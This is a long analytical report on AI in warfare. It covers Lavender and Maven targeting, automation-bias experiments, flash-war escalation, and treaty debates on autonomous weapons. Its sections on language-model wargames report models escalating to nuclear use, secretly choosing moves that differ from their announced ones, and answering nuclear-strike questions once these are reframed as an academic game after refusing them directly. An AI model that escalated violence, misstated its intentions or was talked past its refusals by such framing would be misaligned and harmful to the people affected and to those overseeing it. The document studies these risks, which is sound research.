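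*Machine Failing* (2024) places more blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. The Tornado case supports both diagnoses, since engineers had programmed the overly broad criteria and instructors had taught the crew to trust them. The difference matters for prevention because better training can't give a crew information that the designers never put on the screen. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

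### Twenty seconds for each person

The Patriot crews had to decide quickly because they thought a missile was coming. Israeli officers reviewing suspected low-ranking militants in Gaza usually had no such deadline. Yet one of them spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

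The officers said that Lavender, a system that learned from data on known militants, scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People set the score above which somebody became a potential target. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders, without examining the evidence behind them.

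Officers spent most of the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. But this check would not have caught the men Lavender typically flagged by mistake, including police officers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. The officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

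The same officer said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. The table shows how long reviewing them all would take.

| Time per person | Total hours | Days for 100 officers working ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | about 6,200 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 37 |

At an error rate of 10%, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been misidentified. A hundred officers could have given each person an hour's review in just over five weeks, so the number of people alone did not force the army to settle for 20 seconds each. Its officers were under pressure to attack sooner. One said that on days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the score needed for an attack, and that superiors shouted at them to bring more.

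These totals can't show how many people Israel killed by mistake. Being marked did not always lead to an attack, and the 20-second figure is one man's estimate. If the sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. Lowering the required score would probably have raised the error rate, because it added people with weaker evidence against them. The sample also tested only whether people had links to Hamas, not whether they were fighters or who would be at home when the bomb fell.

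The officers' accounts also conflict on how long the army relied on the system. One said the mass bombing of low-ranking suspects lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army gave its general approval. Another said the army went on to include everyone Lavender had marked.

### What the army denies

The Israeli army rejects the account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The army said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

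Part of this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described a tool that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He added that people made the final decisions. Even if the army's rule about independent checks is real, tired officers may not have followed it at night. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) nonetheless concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

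Some of the officers defended the system. The senior officer who described the 20-second checks said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, because angry people also choose the wrong targets. But it supports using the machine to check a soldier's judgment, and by his account the army had removed most of the soldier's review of the machine's targets.

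Even if the officers' story is true, people made some of the most important decisions. They set the required score and decided how many civilians a strike on a low-ranking suspect could kill, a limit two sources put at 15 or 20. One officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. So Lavender took over judgments about individuals while people kept control of the policy, much as the pension fund's trader sets the limits for a program that sells shares. According to the officers, the army later stopped mass-producing low-ranking targets, partly because of American pressure. Although this came too late for anyone already bombed by mistake, it shows that the army could still change course, which is evidence against a lasting loss of control.

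### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States used AI to help select targets on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

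One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, where a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, may well be right that a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

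Officials involved in that inquiry told Bloomberg that old intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's findings, adds that the system was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. If these reports are accurate, the person who approved the strike mainly lacked independent information, and extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get a newer satellite picture.

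A human decision-maker could have made the same mistake with the same outdated data. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had mistaken its location for that of the intended target, and the databases that should have caught the error were out of date. AI allows an army to act on far more entries in such a database each day, so an error that might once have sat there for months before anyone noticed it can now lead to a strike within hours.

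The sheer number of strikes can also distract commanders from what the strikes are meant to achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months later, Iran was still fighting. This resembles the measurement problem Christiano described. An army can count the targets it hits each day but may learn only much later whether hitting them brought it closer to winning.

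There is little evidence so far that Maven makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Reported harm rose, but Shabibi could not tell which strikes had used the software, and Washington had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. In Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, but the detection could not show who was inside. A commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home.

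### Testing automation bias

Accidents can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators rarely study the cases in which nothing went wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at partly or fully obscured pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the suggestions were wrong, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

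Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Since the suggestions were right or wrong at random, they must have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people changed their answer only when contradicted, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an AI. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most, though few participants were near the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little are overconfident about it, and those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it. Armies that give officers only a short introduction to AI may therefore make them overconfident about it.

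People also deferred to the adviser more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. An extensively tested human adviser was more persuasive than an extensively tested AI, but people preferred the AI when the adviser was still being tested.

The experiment measures reliance on advice better than bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser they believed was well tested. They were also members of the public who faced no consequences. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple recognition task, but an officer who has worked with the same system for a year may behave differently.

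A later experiment came closer to decisions about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers, who again weren't officers, to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown pictures and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, which was less accurate than the volunteers' first judgments. When the robot disagreed with them, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

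### When people trust the machine too little

Teaching officers to distrust machines could also kill people. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but sailors reported during a gun battle that it was descending towards them, and the crew acted on that mistaken belief. The display showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling.

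Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people lost trust in a normally reliable system after seeing it fail, and in which confident people rejected good advice. Hawley sees the same danger in air defense, where crews who interfere too much during a large missile attack could be overwhelmed. More refusals therefore help an army only if its officers are refusing proposals that should be refused.

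### What could make approval count?

A second check helps most when it uses different information from the first. Suppose Lavender had marked 3,700 people wrongly and a reviewer could catch four out of five errors, leaving 740. If half of the errors came from data that the reviewer also relied on, the reviewer would miss all 1,850 of those and 370 of the others, leaving 2,220. The Patriot's query to the Tornado was a weak check for the same reason. After Minab, the American command for the region tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could prevent another Minab if the AI compares old records with new pictures, but not if it only rechecks the same records.

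Armies could also test reviewers by planting errors. A trainer would add a known hospital to a list of proposed targets, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a weapon, and see whether the reviewer refused it. This would distinguish the officers in the first example, who refused equally often but not equally well. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a related idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced failures of the automated adviser during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always enough. The experiment was small and not military, but it supports Hawley's advice to train crews on difficult cases instead of rote drills.

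Evidence for setting time aside comes mainly from accidents such as the Tornado's. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also support it, but they had more obscured pictures as well as less time, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Waiting is also riskier with some targets than with others. A crew facing a ballistic missile may not be able to wait even a few minutes, whereas a school or a family home will still be there in an hour.

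Officers also need to be able to use the time to refuse a strike. Superiors who shout for more targets discourage refusals, and so does an order to treat the machine's choices as decisions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a rule for the whole system, which would require the Pentagon to pause after a strike that gravely harmed civilians and let independent auditors investigate. American stock exchanges already have to halt trading after a 7% fall, but no experiment or war has yet tested such a pause in targeting.

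All of these measures require trained people. Spending an hour reviewing each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would have taken 125 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift. The United States could easily afford that many, but it could not train them in the week before a war, and according to Bloomberg's sources it had been cutting the staff who protect civilians.

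## Could automated forces start or widen a war nobody chose?

In a flash war, two automated forces react to each other and start or spread fighting faster than people can intervene. People may learn of the fighting only after it has begun, whereas an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target at least sees it before the strike. No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from false alarms, wargames and a comparison with financial markets.

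### Four steps to a flash war

Scharre has made the best-known case that a flash war could happen, most recently to 80,000 Hours. His argument has four steps:

1. Both sides automate their forces because each fears that the other will react faster.
2. Neither side can test its machines against the enemy's, which are secret.
3. One side's machines do something unexpected, and the other side's machines respond automatically.
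4. Leaders find out too late to stop the exchange.

The race to automate depends on speed mattering more than judgment. Speed matters more when a ship is under missile attack, but hardly does in a blockade that lasts weeks. Scharre stresses that armies can choose where to automate.

Trading firms can't test their programs against their rivals' either, but they meet those programs in the market every day and can learn from small losses. Armies hide their best systems in peacetime to keep the enemy from studying them, so the first full encounter may come during a crisis.

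The automatic response is the most demanding step because the machines need authority to attack, not just defend. When a Phalanx gun shoots down a missile, it doesn't trigger return fire from the other side. Two fleets could keep such guns in automatic mode for years without setting off a chain reaction. A chain reaction would require something like drones that attack whatever fired at them.

Finally, either the damage has to grow faster than reports can reach the people in charge, or those people have to be unwilling to stop once they know.

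Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives a harmless example of automated systems escalating against each other. In 2011, two booksellers used programs to price the same textbook on insect genetics. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the other at 0.9983 times, so each round of changes raised the price by about 27%. The price reached $23.6 million, which would take about 55 rounds from a starting price of $50. Both programs worked correctly. Multiplying the two numbers would have revealed the problem, but each seller knew only one of them.

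The same essay imagines two countries whose computer networks automatically retaliate when hacked. Country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defenses attack the computers the intrusion came from, A's defenses respond, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Even if people notice, whichever country stops first leaves itself exposed, so both may carry on although they would rather stop.

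### How far the comparison with markets holds

| | Stock market | Two hostile armies | Effect in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Every firm follows the exchange's rules | The laws of war apply, but no rulebook covers how machines react to each other | More dangerous |
| Power to halt everyone | The exchange has it | Nobody has it | More dangerous |
| Undoing mistakes | Exchanges can cancel trades | Governments can only apologize and pay | More dangerous |
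| Shared data | Everyone sees the same prices | Each side sees part of the battle and hides its own plans | More dangerous |
| Speed | Millionths of a second | Seconds to days, except in computer networks | Slower to get out of hand |

The most important difference between markets and war is probably that no one can halt both sides in a war, and an army that pauses alone may lose. In May 2010, a five-second trading pause was enough to bring buyers back. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out that such a pause works because the exchange imposes it on every trader at once.

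Investors also help end a market crash because they can profit from buying good shares cheaply, but nobody profits in that way by stepping between two armies.

After a market crash, regulators can demand every firm's records. After a military clash, each side would have only its own records and would suspect the other of lying about what its machines had done. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988, but it didn't agree to do so until 1996.

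The longer weapons take to reach their targets, the less a conflict can escalate before leaders intervene. Suppose each response is 50% larger than the attack before it, and leaders need ten minutes to learn what is happening and order a halt. If every attack is a missile that flies for five minutes, the two sides have time for two responses, and the second is 2.25 times as large as the original attack. If drones at close range respond every 30 seconds, they have time for 20, and the last would be more than 3,300 times as large.

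Both sides would run out of drones long before that. A trading program can send millions of orders at almost no cost, but an army has to build its weapons and move them into place. A ship traveling at 55 kilometers an hour takes ten hours to join a fight 550 kilometers away, which leaves the two sides plenty of time to talk. So a flash war is most plausible in computer networks, or between forces that already face each other at close range. Nuclear missiles are the exception, because they take only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a single exchange would be catastrophic.

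### A wargame with imagined machines

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players represented China, the United States and American allies, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, describes what happened in the game.

China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side could not work out why. After the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to stop Japanese shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died until the two allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties.

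RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But in the foundation's account, the submarine sinking and the missile attack both look deliberate. People chose to kill after machines had confused the other side and made the early attacks seem low-stakes. This danger differs from the one Scharre describes, and a faster hotline would not necessarily remove it.

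RAND also judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people fight. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but it let China control the pace of events. An army might therefore knowingly give up the safer arrangement. The game is weak evidence, since it was one exercise whose players had to imagine how the AI would behave.

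### Language models in simulated crises

A later study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which simulated similar teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a large group of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

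Of the 21 actions available to the teams, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. About 65% of the human teams that had tried to calm things down before the misfire took aggressive action after it, compared with 86% of such teams simulated by GPT-4o. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the models' choices. An army would have learned very little from using such a model to predict how a cautious or a reckless enemy would respond.

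In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries interacting with one another, all run by the same language model. Each day for two weeks, every country chose from a list of 27 actions, and the researchers ran each starting situation ten times. When the countries began at peace, nuclear actions made up only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices, which still averaged 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged 20 per simulation.

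Developers replaced all these models long ago, so the figures are out of date. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 still matters, because an army could train or buy a model without the usual safety training.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They reran part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%.

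This is good news for anyone who wants a cautious adviser, but the study did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. A government that feared being too timid could also leave the request out, and in a flash war the enemy's instructions matter as much as one's own.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers, each led by a model, over a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, mostly smaller battlefield weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

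GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories about the crisis, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. Still, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may behave very differently when it faces one.

Payne also built in accidents, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. These two cases are the closest any of the experiments came to a war nobody chose. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had just described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

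The rules help explain the results, because whichever side took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. People playing a board game with those rules might also use nuclear weapons freely. Payne had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 situations, varying the countries and wording. In the crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

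Part of the difference between the two studies arises because small chances accumulate over many decisions. Payne's average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules of the game and how each side reacted to the other.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once, so neither an army using the model nor its enemy could plan around its advice.

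### What can a game without stakes show?

People may act more boldly in a wargame than in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die. Language models also respond to how a question is framed, though they could receive much the same text in a game and in a war. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

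So these experiments cannot show how often AI would escalate a real crisis. They are better at showing what can happen, and what changes when researchers alter one condition, such as an instruction or the country the model advises. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is particularly useful because the experts, like the models, faced no real stakes.

Nobody has a good explanation for why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that models learn from books about international relations, which discuss how wars escalate more than how they calm down. Payne wondered whether models lack the fear that restrains people. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear powers and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown.

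### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The early-warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

According to Scharre, Petrov distrusted the satellite system because it was new. He also thought that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense, and the radar crews he called could see nothing. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a malfunction, and he was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Defense One describes a person in Petrov's position as a "human circuit breaker". Scharre doubts that an automated system would have treated its own warning as a possible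 error.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence than it looks. Petrov did not command any missiles, and the generals and political leaders above him would have had to order an attack. A simple program could have made one of his checks by waiting for the radars to confirm the launch. His point about the five missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise. Officers discovered that mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly.

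No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so every alarm reporting such an attack has been false. An officer who ignored all of them would have had as good a record as Petrov. People have also been wrong when the computer was right, as the sailors on the Vincennes were. Petrov's case is better evidence for giving people a second source of information, and time to use it, than for trusting their instincts.

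At workshops held by RAND, experts discussed an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers, which could reduce human error if it proved effective. A current language model could probably point out that five missiles would be an unusually small first strike. But if its advice changes when someone asks again, as often happened in the study by Jensen and colleagues, an officer with minutes to decide may be no better off.

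### Why an incident may stay an incident

A clash between drones becomes a war only if governments commit their main forces, and leaders have kept that decision for themselves. They can also decide against war after a disaster, as Iran and the United States did after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. This control is the strongest reason to doubt that machines could start a war by themselves. It protects less against a war spreading, because leaders who are already fighting have fewer decisions left to make and are more likely to assume that an attack was deliberate.

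Air defenses that can fire automatically have been in service for decades without starting a war. That record is somewhat reassuring about guns that shoot down missiles, though crews have seldom used the automatic modes. We can infer little from it about weapons that would fire back at the launcher.

Governments may also find it easier not to retaliate when they lose only a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it much harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died.

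But the prospect of losing machines rather than people can also encourage leaders to take risks. Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that most scholars expect drones to make leaders more willing to start a conflict, while far fewer have studied what happens next. In RAND's wargame, the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft killed nobody, yet they led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Uncrewed forces could therefore make small clashes more common and each clash less likely to grow, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

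### Slowing things down

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps if an exchange of fire lasts long enough for leaders to use it and if they know what their own weapons have done. The other side also has to believe them when they say an attack was an accident, because a government that attacked on purpose would say the same. Detailed records from the weapon might help convince the other side, though few armies would want to show an enemy how their software works.

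Rivals can also agree to operate their machines in ways that avoid provoking each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. According to Breaking Defense, experts who played a more recent wargame concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused or cheated. Most limits on weapons lose their appeal if the other side ignores them, but a drone that avoids collisions prevents some accidents whatever the other side does.

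A stricter limit would allow machines to shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any attack on whoever fired them. This would prevent automatic retaliation from escalating the conflict, but the enemy's launcher might fire again or drive away while the person decides.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a circuit breaker for the battlefield. Under a treaty, every country's AI systems would track how fast a conflict was growing, for example by the number of fighters and fronts. Past a certain point, they would all pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept running so that commanders could still follow events. The Center acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted without setting off the breaker, and that defenders might lose some battles. A bigger problem is that each side would have to trust the enemy's software to stop as well.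 Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody yet has a method to verify that an advanced AI model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

The most widely accepted limit is that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said this in some form. Israel and North Korea have not. The United States and China said so jointly in November 2024. Other countries can't easily check these promises, but no government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war on its behalf.

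The promises don't cover the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. A president who has ten minutes and a screen full of AI assessments is formally in control, but so was the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. More time would help such a president more than another promise would. A country that is sure some of its missiles would survive an attack, for instance because they are on submarines at sea, can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

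## Which rules keep decisions about force with people?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armies that use them must obey the general law of war, and some have added their own policies. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments gave themselves two more years to draft an international text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### What the law of war already requires

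The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be a school. Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires many states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

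Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a valley for two hours. There are no civilians in the valley at launch. After 90 minutes, families fleeing a nearby village stop to rest beside a tank. The drone recognizes the tank and attacks, whereas a pilot watching live video would first have to consider whether destroying one tank justified killing the families.

Lawyers disagree about whether the commander broke the law. Some argue that the law binds people, not machines, so the only question is whether the decision to launch was reasonable. They add that an artillery shell can't turn back either, and nobody thinks artillery is illegal for that reason. Others reply that the duty to call off an attack means nothing if nobody can tell that something has changed. A shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, while the commander's judgment about the valley was an hour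 and a half old. Governments have had the same argument, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair of the talks asking whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The comparison with artillery is reasonable for a weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes, but it gets weaker as the area and the time grow.

The type of target matters too. A tank is always a military object, but a bus is one only while it carries soldiers. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that such a bus may be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. People are even harder to target lawfully, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is protected but still wears the same uniform. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon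 could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

People also disagree about who is to blame when something goes wrong. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. But courts usually convict people of war crimes only if they intended the harm or knew it would happen. A commander who relied on a well-tested weapon and the person who programmed it may therefore both be innocent of any crime, though the state might still owe compensation.

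None of these duties limits how much an army delegates overall, because the law protects human control only where losing it would endanger civilians. Lawyers judge one weapon or one attack at a time, so an army that let machines choose 1% of its targets this year and 60% in ten years would break no rule, as long as each attack was lawful.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. Its review process is more demanding. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before forces receive it. They must be satisfied that it works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended,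 it must stop or ask for instructions.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do supervised systems like the Phalanx that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Nonlethal measures against equipment, such as jamming, are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive deals with small changes better than most rules do. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those the officials approved. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also report regularly on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These regular reports could reveal a gradual increase that no single review would show.

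However, a weapon is reviewed only if somebody notices that it should be. The owners of a drone like the Altius could make it autonomous by changing an instruction. If a unit did this during a war, there would be no new contract or delivery to alert officials in Washington.

The directive is also only a policy, which the department can change or waive. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that created a board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute, such as the directive. In the same strategy, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

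### Britain and China

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits in advance, so a British commander could probably send the drone into the valley too. Britain has no public equivalent of the American rule that names the officials who must approve such a weapon.

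Since 2018, China has called for a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. Its proposal covered lethal weapons that act without any human involvement from start to finish, that nobody can stop, that kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a Phalanx, a Harpy or the drone at Zaporizhzhia, so China could support it without giving up anything it is known to be building.

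### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most governments that want a treaty favor banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the others. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) used this structure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to go further.

| | Experts' draft of December 2025 | ICRC's additions in August 2026 |
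|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Weapons that target people |
| **Restrict** | Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; a way to deactivate the weapon in time | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |

The experts' bans mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids armies to use indiscriminate weapons of any kind. The restrictions are more useful because limiting how long a weapon may operate, and over what area, would keep a commander's judgment from going out of date the way it did in the valley.

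A ban on targeting people would be new, and it would be the hardest rule to erode. Armies can interpret "context-appropriate" control a little more loosely each year as they get used to their machines, but whether a weapon's target list includes people is a yes-or-no question. The ban would still leave some unclear cases, because a drone that attacks trucks also kills drivers. Opponents can also argue that a machine might one day recognize a surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier. The ICRC's answer is partly that it fears police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire weapons built to target people after the war.

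The experts adopted a final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged them that week to accept nothing weaker than the current draft, but they cut it further. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some countries rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

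One gap matters particularly for gradual delegation. The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, and to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission limits. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting a week after the report, France listed both subjects among those still missing. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time to settle when and how to review modified systems.

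Even under the December wording, reviewers could have missed a slow change. Suppose a drone may search 10 square kilometers, and each software update extends this by 20%. If reviewers compare each version with the one before, they may never see a significant change, yet after ten updates the drone searches 62 square kilometers. With almost no extra work, a treaty could require them to compare each version with the one they originally approved, which would show an increase of 73% after three updates.

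### What governments agreed in November

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. In August he and the ICRC's president renewed their joint appeal for one and warned that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC asked governments to use November's conference in Geneva to approve treaty negotiations for 2027.

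Support had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

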